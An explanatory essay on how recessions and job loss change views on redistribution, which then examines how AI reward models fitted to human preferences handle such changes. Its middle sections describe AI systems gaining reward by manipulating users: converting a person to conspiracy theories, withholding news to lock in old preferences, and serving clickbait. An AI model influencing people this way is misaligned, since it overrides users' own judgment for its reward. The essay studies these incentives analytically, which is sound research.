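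His data can't show whether they did, because it contains no information on individual voters. It also records who led the government, and in a country with many parties, a leader can lose office even after her party gains votes. Part of the difference between short and long downturns may simply be that voters punish whoever is in power, and a long downturn gives them more elections to do it in.

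### Recessions experienced in youth

A recession might change young people's views permanently even if it changes older people's only for a while. Many psychologists think political views form most readily during the "impressionable years", roughly ages 18 to 25, and change little afterward. Two rival ideas are that people gradually become less open to change throughout life and that they stay open to it until they die.

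Giuliano and Spilimbergo trace the early evidence to Krosnick and Alwin (1989), who used two American panels of 1,132 and 1,320 adults. People aged 18 to 25 changed their political preferences most, and this tendency dropped immediately after that age. However, the age groups were small, and the study could not separate the effect of being young from that of belonging to a particular generation. Schuman and Scott (1989) found a similar pattern in memory. When they asked 1,140 Americans to name important events of the past 50 years, those who had been about 16 to 24 during the Second World War were the most likely to mention it.

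Ordinary learning could also make the young more responsive. If a woman of 20 has followed the economy for four years, a recession in the fifth year is a fifth of what she has seen. For a woman of 50 who has followed it for 34 years, the same recession is a thirty-fifth. The younger woman should therefore change her mind more at first. But by the time she is 50, the recession will be only a thirty-fifth of her own experience, so her view should have moved most of the way back, whereas under the impressionable-years account it should not have.

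In January 2023, the Review of Economic Studies retracted the best-known study of this question, Giuliano and Spilimbergo's *Growing Up in a Recession* (2014), because its findings could not be replicated. The paper had reported that Americans who had lived through a recession when young believed more in luck than in effort, wanted more redistribution and tended to vote for left-wing parties. The original code and data no longer exist, and a new analysis of very similar data did not support the results. According to the retraction notice, the likely cause was a coding error.

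Giuliano and Spilimbergo then repeated the analysis with more years and more countries, and found the opposite. In the new analysis, people who lived through a recession in their youth tended to vote further to the right and want less redistribution. The method compares people of the same age who grew up in different parts of the United States, only some of which were in recession at the time. This rules out anything that a whole generation shared, such as a war, as the explanation. The effect on voting is 50% larger than the effect of being unemployed, even though the recession may have happened decades earlier.

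The question is still open. Bietenbeck and Thiemann (2023), in *Revisiting the effect of growing up in a recession*, used two of the original paper's three datasets and reproduced its leftward result for questions that ask directly about redistribution. Their results for other outcomes were less clear. Adding recent survey years gave similar results, so the longer period probably didn't cause the reversal that Giuliano and Spilimbergo found. Bietenbeck reports that a different survey, the International Social Survey Programme, also supports the leftward result.

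Two teams have used much the same data to reach opposite conclusions about redistribution, so the direction of the result must depend on choices researchers make in the analysis. Until someone identifies those choices, neither result is a safe basis for predicting what today's young people will want at 50.

Evidence from other groups suggests a move to the right. Giuliano and Spilimbergo describe research by Carreri and Teso (2023) on members of the US Congress born after 1911. Members whose home state had been in recession during their early adulthood were about 0.15 of a standard deviation more conservative on redistribution than others in the same Congress. The difference was about as large between members of the same party, so it did not arise just because recessions led future politicians to join the Republicans. It did not appear on policies unrelated to redistribution. But members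 of Congress are unusual, and people who did well after a recession may have drawn a different lesson from it than people who didn't.

Giuliano and Spilimbergo report that Abramitzky and colleagues (2023) compared Israeli kibbutzim that a financial crisis between 1989 and 1996 had hit hard with others that it had hit less. Kibbutzim are communities that traditionally shared property and income. Members of the harder-hit kibbutzim moved to the right in national elections and became less supportive of socialist parties and more supportive of a freer labour market. At first, the change was similar across ages, but it lasted only among younger members.

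This fits the impressionable-years account better than it fits ordinary learning, which predicts that the young would have moved further at the start. The direction is harder to interpret. Abramitzky and colleagues think the crisis led members to question their socialist system. By the same reasoning, a recession in the United States should make young people question markets and move left, as the retracted paper reported. If Americans move right instead, then people in recessions are not simply rejecting whatever system they have.

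Greater selfishness doesn't explain a move to the right very well either. Giuliano and Spilimbergo describe a study by Bietenbeck and colleagues (2023) of about 65,000 people in 75 countries, which found that a recession in the impressionable years made people less prosocial for the rest of their lives. Most of this effect came from a weaker inclination to return favours. Altruism, meaning a willingness to help others at one's own expense, did not change detectably. In the United States, Cotofan and colleagues (2024) found that people whose regions had low incomes when they were young were less open to immigrants, whom they saw as competitors for jobs and welfare. People with this view may vote for the right while still wanting generous benefits for citizens.

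*Experiencing Booms and Busts in the Welfare State and Support for Redistribution* raises the possibility that, in Europe, the direction of the effect also depends on how generous unemployment benefits were at the time. A young person who sees her parents live decently on benefits during a slump learns that the welfare state works, while one who sees them receive very little may conclude that it is not worth paying for, or that it should be much better. The average effect across countries with very different benefits could therefore be positive, negative or zero.

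### What a poll taken in a boom or a slump measures

Even in a slump, a poll mostly records the views of people who still have jobs. If everyone were like Dana, who wants a tax of 4% when she is in work and 20% when she is not, the average answer would be 4.8% in a boom with 5% out of work and 6.4% in a slump with 15% out of work. For the average to be lower in the slump than in the boom, as it was in the American and British panels, people in work would have to want less than about 2.1% during the slump. They would then have a third view, held while they are secure but the country is in trouble, that differs from Dana's views in the boom and after her layoff.

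The wording of the question can also determine which way opinion seems to move. In Dana's scheme, when one person in ten is out of work, a 5% tax pays each unemployed person 45. When unemployment rises to 15%, the same tax pays only 28, and keeping the benefit at 45 takes a tax of 7.9%. A voter who thinks 45 is the right benefit and accepts the higher tax will seem to have become more generous if a pollster asks about taxes, but not if he asks about the benefit. Another voter, who thinks 5% is the most anyone should pay, will seem unchanged if asked about taxes but less generous if asked about benefits. The British survey asked about taxes and spending together, so it could not have distinguished these two voters.

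Answers to whether government should spend more than it does now are the hardest to compare over time, because government spending differs between booms and slumps. Pollsters could instead ask what benefit an unemployed person should receive and what tax the respondent would accept to pay for it. They would also need to tell respondents the unemployment rate, since people who assume different rates are answering different questions.

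In the Japanese results, the average answer was 3.61 before the pandemic and 3.60 after it, even though richer and poorer people had swapped positions on the question. A poll that reported only the averages would miss this change. Interviewing the same people in both periods reveals it, as does reporting the answers separately by income and employment status.

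## What an AI learns from preferences recorded at one moment

Like a poll, the data used to train an AI on human preferences record what people wanted when they were asked. A reader who knows a poll's date can look up whether the country was in recession, but the usual training method gives an AI neither the date of each answer nor the person's circumstances.

### How comparisons become a reward function

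When people compare pairs of answers, engineers fit a reward function R to their picks. As *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) sets out, the usual formula for the chance that someone prefers answer a to answer b is

1 / (1 + e^(R(b) − R(a)))

If the scores are equal, each answer has an even chance of being preferred. A lead of 2.2 gives the higher-scoring answer a 90% chance. The score, R, depends only on the question and the answer. Even if someone recorded when the person chose and whether she had a job, the fitting doesn't use that information.

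Suppose an interviewer asks Dana once a year for ten years to choose between a 4% tax and a 20% tax. She picks 4% in the nine years when she has a job and 20% in the year when she doesn't. The model that best fits her answers gives 4% a lead of ln 9, or about 2.2, which merges her two firm views into a single view that she seems slightly unsure about. A woman who always wants 4% but misreads the question one time in ten would produce the same lead, as would ten people who never change their minds, nine of whom want 4% and one of whom wants 20%.

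Training a system to give the highest-scoring answer removes even that trace of the bad year, because the system then recommends 4% every time, including when Dana is out of work. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) reports the same problem in experiments with language models. Methods that assume fixed preferences treat changed preferences as errors in the data, so they learn the old preference if the data contain more of it.

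### A model in which the person can change

Carroll and colleagues replace the single reward function with a model in which the person can change. The model includes the state of the world and the person's mindset, which covers anything that affects her judgment, including her beliefs and moods. Each mindset has its own reward function. A transition rule gives the probability of each new state and mindset, given the present ones and the action the AI chooses.

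For Dana, the state is whether she has a job, the mindsets are her good-times view and her bad-times view, and the AI's action is to set a tax rate for the year. Suppose a year's score falls with the distance between the actual rate t and the rate she favours, t*:

score = −(t − t*)²

Here a 20% tax scores −256 in the good-times view, where t* is 4, and 0 in the bad-times view, where t* is 20.

Each of Dana's mindsets has a reward function that covers every year, including years when she is in the other mindset. While she is working, for example, she already has an opinion about what the tax should be when she isn't. Carroll and colleagues call a case normatively ambiguous if no policy (a rule for what the AI should do in each situation) is best according to every mindset the person could come to have. Dana's case is ambiguous on these scores because one mindset's best policy is a 4% tax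 in all years and the other's is 20% in all years.

Whether the real Dana's case is ambiguous depends on why her answer changed. If only her need changed, and all she ever cares about is this year's money, she has one reward function throughout. In either mindset she would endorse the same selfish policy of low taxes while she works and high benefits while she doesn't. If the layoff changed only her estimate of her risk, then under the insurance model described earlier, she would want 10% in either mindset once she knew the true risk. Her case is ambiguous only if her idea of fairness changed, because she would then have two reward functions that would disagree even if she knew all the facts.

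Carroll and colleagues lean towards sorting the cases this way, since they think a change in beliefs, or in something like hunger, should generally not count as a change in the reward function. But they point out that current methods for learning rewards can't separate beliefs and states like hunger from preferences. Fitting a system to Dana's answers would therefore produce two conflicting reward functions, whichever explanation was true.

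### Eight objectives and what they recommend for Dana

When a person would score outcomes differently in different mindsets, a designer has to choose which mindset's score to use for each outcome. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing. The table applies them to ten years of Dana's life, in which she loses her job in year 5 and finds another in year 6. It assumes for now that the AI can set any rate and can't affect her views.

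| Objective | Whose view scores the outcomes | If her change is temporary | If her change is lasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | The one she starts with | 4% throughout | 4% throughout |
| Real-time reward | The one she holds each year | 20% in year 5, otherwise 4% | 20% from year 5 |
| Final reward | The one she ends with | 4% throughout | 20% throughout |
| Myopic reward | The one she holds now, looking one step ahead | As real-time | As real-time |
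| Constrained real-time reward | The one she holds each year, but the AI must not alter how her views develop | As real-time | As real-time |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have held without the AI | See below | See below |
| Privileged reward | One that somebody has picked as correct | That view's rate | That view's rate |
| ParetoUD | All of them | Depends on the existing rate | Depends on the existing rate |

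A model fitted in a good year and never updated follows the initial reward, so it always recommends 4%. If the change lasts, final reward has the odd result that 20% was the right rate even in the four years when Dana opposed it. The AI would need to foresee the layoff to act on this, but a system that learns from people's judgments after the event can be trained towards final reward. Carroll and colleagues say this resembles the usual training of chatbots, in which people compare answers they have already read.

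ParetoUD allows a policy only if it scores at least as well as inaction under every mindset, and then looks for one that can't be improved under one mindset without getting worse under another. If the existing tax is 2%, the AI may raise it to anything from 4% to 6%, since 6% is no worse than 2% under the good-times view. But if the existing tax is between 4% and 20%, any change is worse under one of Dana's views, so the AI must leave the tax alone. Two countries with identical people would therefore keep different taxes if one started at 8% and the other at 15%.

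Privileged reward works well if somebody has picked the right view, but picking it is the hard part. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), which builds on the same model, concludes that alignment is underdetermined without an assumption about which of a person's changing preferences should count.

### When an AI gains by changing the person

The table makes the objectives look better than they are, because real systems affect the people they serve. Suppose parliament has fixed the tax at 4%, and an assistant trained on real-time reward can only talk to Dana. Each year scores −256 if she holds her bad-times view and 0 if she holds her good-times view. The assistant could raise its score by helping her find a job, if that restores her old view, or by persuading her that people without work deserve very little. Both bring the score to 0, so this objective does not favor helping her over persuading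 her.

If parliament had fixed the tax at 20%, the assistant would receive more reward if Dana lost her job, because she would then want the rate she already had. A better reward function would also count her income, and a large enough weight on income would remove this incentive. But the designer would have to find that weight and do the same for everything else in Dana's life that affects what she wants.

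Carroll and colleagues work through a similar case. An AI can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer. At first he rates this at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once he believes, he rates each further showing at 100. Over two steps, leaving him alone scores 20 in total and converting him scores 0. Over three, the totals are 30 and 100. The researchers prove a general version for settings in which a person can change once and can't change back. If the long-run average score is higher after the change, a system that maximises real-time reward and plans far enough ahead will bring the change about.

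Final reward is worse in this respect, because Bob's original objection doesn't count and the system can gain reward by changing his mind even over a single step. Making the system short-sighted doesn't reliably help. A recommender that looks one step ahead may serve clickbait because it gets a click now, even though the user later trusts it less. A system that planned further ahead would take the lost trust into account.

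A system that maximises the initial reward may gain by preventing the person from forming new preferences, even though it gains nothing by giving them new ones. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They illustrate it with a cooking game in which a player starts out liking to deliver plates but would come to enjoy handling onions if he tried it. A robot that maximises his initial reward has an incentive to stop him from ever picking up an onion. Similarly, an assistant fitted to Dana's good-times view, and able to choose her news, would have an incentive to withhold anything that might lead her to vote for a higher tax.

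Refitting the model every year would solve the simple problem of a layoff the system played no part in, since the next round of questions would pick up the 20%. It might not fix lock-in, because if the system has kept her from changing her mind, she will give the same answer again and the new data will seem to confirm the old model.

Optimizing the initial reward can also lead people to abandon the preferences it was based on. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though poetry wouldn't make him happy. An AI serving that ambition helps him become one. He finds that he hates it, but the AI keeps encouraging him.

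### Changes that the AI did not cause

Dana came to want a higher tax because her employer laid her off, not because an AI persuaded her. It seems natural that a system should accept changes like hers and ignore changes it caused. To make this distinction precise, Carroll and colleagues define influence as any difference between how a person's mindset develops under the AI and how it would have developed if the AI had always done nothing. The natural shifts objective then scores each year by the views the person would have held without the AI.

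Taken literally, their formula averages the views Dana would hold across all the ways her life might have gone, weighted by probability, rather than using the view she would have held in her actual circumstances. If she has a one in ten chance of being out of work each year, and holds her bad-times view only then, the best rate is the 5.6% found earlier by averaging the answers of a whole society of people like her. That rate applies every year, including the one in which she has no job. If a layoff instead changed her view for good, the chance that she would hold the bad-times view would grow each year, reaching 41% by the fifth. The AI would then set a rate of about 10.6%, even if she had never lost a job.

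A designer could repair this by taking as given any event that the AI didn't cause. The repaired objective gives 20% after the layoff, as the real-time objective does, but without the incentive to persuade Dana. This is an improvement, but it leaves her case unsettled. The objective counts a view as natural if the AI didn't cause it, whether the view comes from panic or from learning how long a job search takes. The objective also gives no credit for correcting mistakes. If an AI told Dana that people like her are out of work one year in ten, and she settled on 10% as a result, it would still have to score outcomes by the 4% or 20% that she would have wanted without knowing this. The AI can still do harm while pursuing a natural view, as it does with the poet.

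The constrained objective goes further and forbids any policy that would change how her views develop. For tax policy this may rule out nearly everything, because living under generous or meagre benefits can change what people think of them. It is also unclear what doing nothing would mean for a system that must set a rate, since keeping last year's rate is also a choice and will affect some people's views.

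Carroll and colleagues doubt that any general formula can separate good changes from bad ones. They compare Bob with Diana, who is tired and wants her AI trainer to leave her alone, but would be glad of its nudges after exercising. The numbers in the two examples are identical, so any formula that protects Bob from conversion also stops the AI from nudging Diana. Most people would want to protect Bob, and many would want the AI to nudge Diana. Dana's numbers could also be the same whether she had learned something from her layoff or had only been frightened by it, so someone would need to know more than the numbers to treat those cases differently.

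### How often people give different answers

A designer has to know that a person's view has changed before applying any of these objectives. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for inconsistent answers in two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. They explain that more widely used datasets lack the repeated questions or timing information needed for this test. Data like that would not reveal Dana's two views, because she would appear only once, on an unknown date.

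The same limit applies when an AI company asks the public once what rules its models should follow. If the company recorded respondents' employment status, it could check whether people without jobs answered differently, but not whether losing a job had changed anyone's answer.

People often contradict themselves when asked the same question again, even when nothing in their lives has changed. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, and repeated some of the questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks. When the choice was easy, people gave the same answer about 99% of the time. On controversial choices, they departed from their usual answer about 10 to 18% of the time, mostly when they seemed to rate the two patients almost equally. Only 5 of the 52 people in the larger of the paper's two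 studies never changed an answer.

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session. Models of the same person in different sessions agreed on about 80% of all possible choices, only slightly more than the roughly 74% for models of different people. Much of the disagreement between models of the same person comes from the fitting. When the researchers replaced people's answers with those of a fixed rule applied perfectly, models fitted to different sessions still agreed on only about 88% of choices.

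Some of the same researchers later ran a larger study of kidney allocation, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025). They analysed 404 people who completed three to five sessions, and found that answers to a repeated question changed between 6 and 20% of the time. Models predicted the least stable people's choices worse, with error rates 5 to 16 percentage points higher than for the most stable. For the least stable people, the models also tended to get worse over time.

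Judgments of chatbot answers seem no steadier. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people compared pairs of answers twice, three days apart, and preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. In PRISM, one person rated an identical exchange of greetings three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100.

Inconsistency on this scale would hide the effect of job loss unless the data recorded employment. Suppose 1,000 people answer a question about welfare twice, and 15% of them switch for no particular reason, about 75 in each direction. Suppose also that 50 of the 1,000 lose their jobs between the interviews and that this raises their support by 24 points, the American estimate. Job loss then adds 12 people to those who switch towards more welfare. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 12 between the two directions, so an analyst who sees only the answers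 can't tell the effect from chance. If she knows which 50 people lost their jobs, she can look at them separately. Chance would typically produce a difference of only about 3 in that group, so a difference of 12 would stand out clearly.

Common ways of cleaning the data could make matters worse. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) proposes checking whether paid raters work carefully by giving them some items twice and comparing the answers. This is reasonable if both answers come within a week. If they came a year apart, Dana would look careless, and a company that dropped inconsistent raters would tend to drop those whose lives had changed. Such filtering can change the overall result. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters judged requests to an AI about 13 points less harmful on a 100-point scale, and when Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority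 verdict reversed for 18.6% of the requests.

### Assistants that remember

An assistant that remembers past conversations could supply information about the user that the standard formula leaves out. The reward function in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* depends on the user's stored memories as well as the question and the answer, so it could in principle score the same tax rate differently before and after the user is laid off.

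Knowing more about a person doesn't guarantee a better answer, however. The researchers had 87 people compare answers written with and without their own memories. With ordinary instructions, people preferred the answer that used the memories 39% of the time and the one that didn't 42% of the time, and saw no difference the rest of the time. With instructions to use personal details wherever possible, the figures were 35% and 49%.

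Assistants are also poor at working out what an event in someone's life implies about their preferences. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simulated users who chat with an assistant for six months. A user might mention that she has become a chief executive without saying that she now wants blunter advice. The assistant must then choose among five replies, one of which often suits her old preference. The best of 25 models chose correctly 52.8% of the time, on questions selected to be hard. All 25 did worse when a preference had changed, and their wrong answers matched the old preference slightly more often than chance would explain.

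Li and colleagues also gave 200 questions about changed preferences to two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, which answered 28.5% and 63.5% correctly. Cutting the history down to the relevant conversations didn't help. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised GPT-6 Astra's accuracy from 27% to 49% and Gemini 4 Argon's from 58% to 69%.

In these tests, the event always determines the correct new value of a changed preference, but real events are much less informative. To make their simulation realistic, Li and colleagues followed 160 people for 13 weeks and asked about everyday preferences before and after an event each person had planned. Only 17.5% of the events came with a large shift in several related preferences, and some of those shifts may have been ordinary inconsistency, which the count doesn't correct for. Losing a job is a bigger shock than most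 planned events, but about two thirds of the American Republicans who lost theirs still did not support more welfare spending. An assistant that hears about a layoff would do better to ask whether the person's view of welfare has changed than to assume it has, because that assumption would usually be wrong.

### Methods for preferences that drift

If nobody tells the system that a preference has changed, it has to detect the change from new answers. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that if a preference can switch without warning, a system that never uses feedback on its own actions keeps making mistakes at a steady rate. A system that updates after its first error makes only about one mistake per switch. The proof assumes that the feedback reveals the right action, which is more realistic when someone is ordering breakfast than when they are choosing a tax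 rate.

An earlier approach gives less weight to older answers. *Right Now, Wrong Then* applied it to language models in 2024, and its method beat standard training when preferences had drifted far and matched it when they hadn't. *Controllable AI* (2026) still cites such discounting as a remedy for an outdated reward function.

Suppose discounting makes each of Dana's yearly answers count half as much as the one after it. After many years at 4%, one answer of 20% moves the weighted average to 12%. If she then returns to 4%, the average falls to 8% after one year and 6% after two. If she stays at 20%, it rises to 16% and then 18%. The system lags behind her either way, and her answers up to the year of the layoff don't show which path she is on. *PREFER* (2026), which learns from each interaction with a simulated user, also follows a shift with a delay.

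*PEARL* (2026) tests its method on simulated users whose preferences shift quickly, as after a change in life circumstances, and then settle at new values. This matches the Dutch panel, where the change lasted. But in the American and Swedish panels, people's views mostly returned to where they had started, and a method tuned for lasting change might discard the old view too readily.

All these methods treat the newest preference as the correct one. Keswani and colleagues argue that this is appropriate when a person has reconsidered and reached a better view, but that methods should resist noise when answers vary because of tiredness or inattention. They could seldom tell which kind of change they were seeing. Some participants relied on fewer facts about the patients in later sessions, which might mean they had worked out what mattered to them or were getting bored.

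Repeated interviews can fix part of this. Asking again within days measures how inconsistent people's answers ordinarily are, and asking again after months shows how much more their answers change over time. Interviews that continue after a person has found work can also separate temporary changes from lasting ones. But people drop out of long studies. Of the 1,410 people who began the study by Keswani and colleagues, only 132 completed all five sessions and passed the attention checks, even though the sessions were only days apart. A study long enough to follow people through a layoff and a recovery would probably lose many of them, perhaps most often those who were struggling.

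Choices alone rarely show why a view changed, even over repeated interviews, so Keswani and colleagues recommend also asking people for their reasons. An interviewer could ask Dana how likely she thinks she is to lose her job and what she thinks people without work deserve. Her answers would help separate risk from fairness, though not perfectly, since people can sincerely hold beliefs they adopted because it suited them.

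## Which of a person's own views should count

Even after an interviewer finds out why Dana wanted a 4% tax while she was working and a 20% tax after her layoff, a designer has to decide how much each view should count. The table gives six rules for this, with the tax rate each would produce if people like her are out of work one year in ten.

| Rule | Rate for Dana |
|---|---|
| Follow the view she holds now | 4% in work, 20% out of work |
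| Average her views over her life | 5.6%, or 12% if both views count equally |
| Trust the bad-times view more | Closer to 20% |
| Trust the good-times view more | Closer to 4% |
| Keep what she learned and discount what she stood to gain | 10%, if all she learned was her true risk |
| Follow the view she would defer to | Depends on her answer |

### Following the present view

Doing what Dana wants now respects her autonomy, her right to run her life by her own judgment. If she asked an assistant to help her argue for higher benefits and it answered that she had opposed them two years ago, she could fairly object that she had changed her mind. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) gives a related reason to favour present values. He argues that if people had to weigh all their past, present and future values equally, some would feel alienated from their own decisions.

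But a decision can remain in force after the person's view has changed. In one of Pettigrew's examples, a pension scheme lets Fernando make a binding promise to give a tenth of his payments to charity once he retires. He would like to sign, but he knows that by then he will want the money to go to his children. If he signs, he puts his present view ahead of the one he will hold when the money is paid.

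Preferences that shift with a person's fortunes are an especially serious problem for insurance, because people have to keep paying in years when they get nothing back. When some people are working and others are out of work, no single rate can satisfy everyone's current view.

The rule works well for choices that mainly affect one person and that she can easily reverse, such as what to have for dinner, and a defender could limit it to those. For longer commitments, an appeal to autonomy doesn't settle whether Fernando's autonomy now matters more than his autonomy at retirement. Pettigrew (2021) remarks in *Autonomy for Changing Selves* that philosophers have hardly considered what changing preferences mean for autonomy.

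### Averaging over a life

Pettigrew would have Dana think of herself as a group whose members are her past, present and future selves. Her present self decides for the group by taking a weighted average of how much each self values each outcome. With the scores used earlier, which fall with the square of the distance from the rate she favours, and with weights that match the time she spends in and out of work, she would choose t to maximise

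−0.9(t − 4)² − 0.1(t − 20)²

The best rate is 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 20% = 5.6%. Equal weights give 12%. They count a year out of work nine times as heavily as a year in work, though they may sound fairer. At 12%, someone without a job receives 108, which is more than the 88 a worker keeps.

Averaging makes sense because all of Dana's selves have to live under the tax. But it can give weight to views she has abandoned, and many philosophers find that strange. Derek Parfit, the source of the earlier example about a would-be poet, wrote that when he was young he had most wanted to be a poet himself, and that "This desire was not conditional on its own persistence." He asked whether the desire gave him any reason to write poems after he had lost it. Richard Brandt thought it odd for anyone to base a decision partly on what he wanted ten years earlier.

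Pettigrew defends giving weight to past values with the case of Roshni, whose late grandmother worked long hours and gave up her own interests for the family's education. Roshni is nearly undecided about going to university, and lets her grandmother's wish that she should go decide the matter. Few people would call that a mistake. Pettigrew argues that our past selves also make sacrifices for us, and that if we have justly benefited from certain sacrifices, we should give some weight to the values of the selves who made them. Dana's case fits this argument well, because the taxes she paid while working helped to fund her benefit.

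Parfit's remark about persistence also helps show which of Dana's old views still matter. If she wanted low taxes only because she was the one paying them, her wish depended on having a job and can be dropped without loss when the job ends. But if she thought high taxes were unjust no matter who paid them, she meant that view to apply to her years out of work too.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues object in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that averaging doesn't settle how to weight past, present and future, and that it overlooks the practical unity that makes someone one person rather than a series of moments. On weights, Pettigrew replies that people may reasonably favour the selves they are more closely connected to, through shared memories, shared values or sacrifice. He thinks rationality seldom requires any particular set of weights. He may be right, but that gives little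 guidance to a designer, whose choice of equal weights more than doubles Dana's tax.

Averaging can also preserve mistakes. In the insurance model described earlier, Dana's 4% and 20% are two estimates of the same risk, which is really 10%. Weighting each estimate by how long she held it gives an average of 5.6%, which is still wrong. Pettigrew avoids this by averaging only values and using the present self's beliefs throughout. Once Dana knows the true risk, she would apply it to every self's values, and the weights would matter only if her selves still disagreed.

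### Whether security or hardship distorts judgment more

Secure people may be bad at imagining what they would want in hardship. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, review evidence that people know which way their tastes will change but underestimate by how much. They model the error, which they call projection bias, as

predicted value = (1 − α) × true future value + α × value in the present state

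where α is 0 for someone who predicts perfectly and 1 for someone who expects her tastes never to change.

In one experiment, office workers chose snacks to receive a week later, at a time of day when they would be either hungry or full. The table gives the percentage who chose an unhealthy snack.

| | Would be hungry on delivery | Would be full on delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry when choosing | 78% | 42% |
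| Full when choosing | 56% | 26% |

If people choose correctly when their present and future hunger match, then full people should have gone from 26% to 78% when choosing for a hungry afternoon. They reached only 56%, which implies an α of about 0.42. Hungry people should have dropped from 78% to 26% when choosing for a time when they would be full, but they dropped only to 42%, which implies an α of about 0.31. So hungry people made the mistake too, though a little less.

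This is a problem for anyone who wants to use projection bias to favour Dana's bad-times view. Take the insurance model with a true risk of one in ten, and let a and b be how much she thinks money matters to her out of work and in work, apart from the effect of having less of it. Her preferred long-run rate is then

t = 0.1a / (0.9b + 0.1a)

If the true values are a = 2 and b = 1, the best rate is 18.2%. With an α of 0.4, Dana thinks a is only 1.6 when she is working, and chooses 15.1%. When she is out of work, she gets a right but thinks b is 1.4, because she underestimates how much less urgent money will feel once she is working again, and she chooses 13.7%. Both rates are too low because insurance is useful when good and bad years differ, and projection bias makes them look more alike whether or not she is working.

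Secure people may make the opposite mistake about lasting hardship and overestimate how bad it is. On a scale where 0 is as bad as death and 1 is perfect health, people who were not patients rated life on long-term kidney dialysis at 0.39, while dialysis patients rated their own lives at 0.56. Loewenstein and colleagues attribute much of this gap to a failure to foresee how much people adapt. Secure people may likewise think a long spell without work is worse than it is if it resembles chronic illness, but they may underestimate how bad it is if it is more like hunger.

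Experience also teaches people facts, such as whether the benefit covers the rent. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that designers who need judgments about harm might choose the raters most affected by it, partly because they tend to know more about it. With a tax, people without jobs know more about the benefit and workers know more about the cost. Dana knows about both once she is back in work, which is a good reason to ask her again then, before her memory of being out of work fades.

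The case for trusting the view a person holds in good times is that distress can narrow their judgment. Pettigrew discusses Bill, a lifelong atheist who has always valued facing death without religion but is terrified on his deathbed and wants a priest. Pettigrew thinks Bill's values haven't changed, but fear has broken their usual link to his actions, as a craving does when someone takes a chocolate she has resolved not to eat. A laid-off worker who demands a 20% tax in her first week without a wage might be in a similar state. The evidence that newly unemployed Americans became too pessimistic about national unemployment gives this some support.

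Pettigrew contrasts Bill with Brenda, another atheist, who converts after several days in front of Michelangelo's *Pietà* and is then fatally injured on her way home. Few people would tell her to ignore her new faith, because she came to it calmly. People can also come to new views calmly through hardship. Comfort distorts judgment too, as when the participants in the laboratory experiment described earlier credited their high incomes to their own work. A designer could reasonably discount what Dana says in the first weeks after a layoff and ask again once she has adjusted. That would filter out some of the panic without dismissing everything she says while she is out of work.

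### Learning to want less

Hardship can make people want less. In the fable that the philosopher Jon Elster made famous in this field, a fox decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Philosophers call such preferences adaptive. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, a textbook chapter by Ingrid Robeyns, explains why adaptive preferences worry the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. Sen observes that someone who is hungry, ill and homeless may still report being satisfied if she has learned to hope for little. Nussbaum is concerned with people who don't want basic opportunities because injustice, ignorance or habit has deformed their preferences.

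If Dana were out of work for three years, she might stop asking for 20% and settle for 8%. An AI that trusted the views people hold in bad times would give the smallest benefit to those who had been in trouble longest. It would also treat her lower demand as a sign that she needed less.

It is unclear how common adaptive preferences are. Robeyns cites Tania Burchardt's study of people born in Britain in 1970. Among those who could have stayed in full-time education at sixteen, the ones who had grown up deprived were less likely to choose it. Robeyns also cites David Clark, who finds only limited support for the adaptation argument in research on development. The philosopher Serene Khader warns that outsiders can easily misread a practical constraint or a sensible trade-off as an adaptive preference. For example, an unemployed woman may ask for a smaller benefit because she expects a larger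 one to come with stricter rules. Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, notes that few writers would disregard adaptive preferences altogether.

Colburn (2011) argues in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* that adaptive preferences are bad because they involve covert influence, meaning that the person is necessarily unaware of what explains her preference. Someone who deliberately cultivates cheaper tastes because she has less money is making a sensible adjustment, and she is still deciding for herself. The fox in the fable couldn't go on believing that the grapes were sour if he saw that he believed it only because he couldn't reach them, so he isn't deciding for himself.

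This suggests telling Dana the likely cause of her view and seeing whether she keeps it. The same test should apply to people who are doing well. If the Spanish participants stopped believing in earned entitlement because the belief had become uncomfortable, they were under covert influence. A manager is under the same kind of influence if she comes to believe that pay reflects merit because that makes her own pay easier to enjoy.

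### Keeping what she learned and discounting what she stood to gain

It seems reasonable to count whatever Dana learned from her layoff and ignore the part of her shift that came from self-interest. What she learned about her risk stays true after she finds work, but her need for money this year is not in itself a reason for other people to want a higher tax.

To apply the rule, a designer has to divide her 16-point shift into parts. An interviewer could try to do this by asking three questions before and after the layoff. The answers here are invented.

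| What should the tax be ... | In work | After the layoff |
|---|---|---|
| where you live, starting now? | 4% | 20% |
| where you live, starting in five years? | 4% | 14% |
| in a distant country where one worker in ten is out of work each year? | 8% | 11% |

Delaying the start removes most of her present need, so need accounts for 6 of the 16 points. In the distant country she has no stake and already knows the risk, so the 3-point rise there looks like a new idea of fairness. The other 7 points come from what she learned about her own risk. Counting only those 7 gives 11%, and counting the change in fairness as well gives 14%. The interviewer should also ask how likely she thinks she is to lose her job, and compare the estimates of people like her with the share of them who do lose their jobs, because fear may have pushed her estimate too high.

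Even with these answers, the parts could be mislabelled. Someone who has lived on the benefit knows what it covers and would use that knowledge when setting a rate for strangers, so the 3 points may reflect that knowledge rather than a sense of fairness. The game that Barr and her co-authors ran in Spain is less open to this problem, because players don't need to know what unemployment is like to divide a few euros among strangers.

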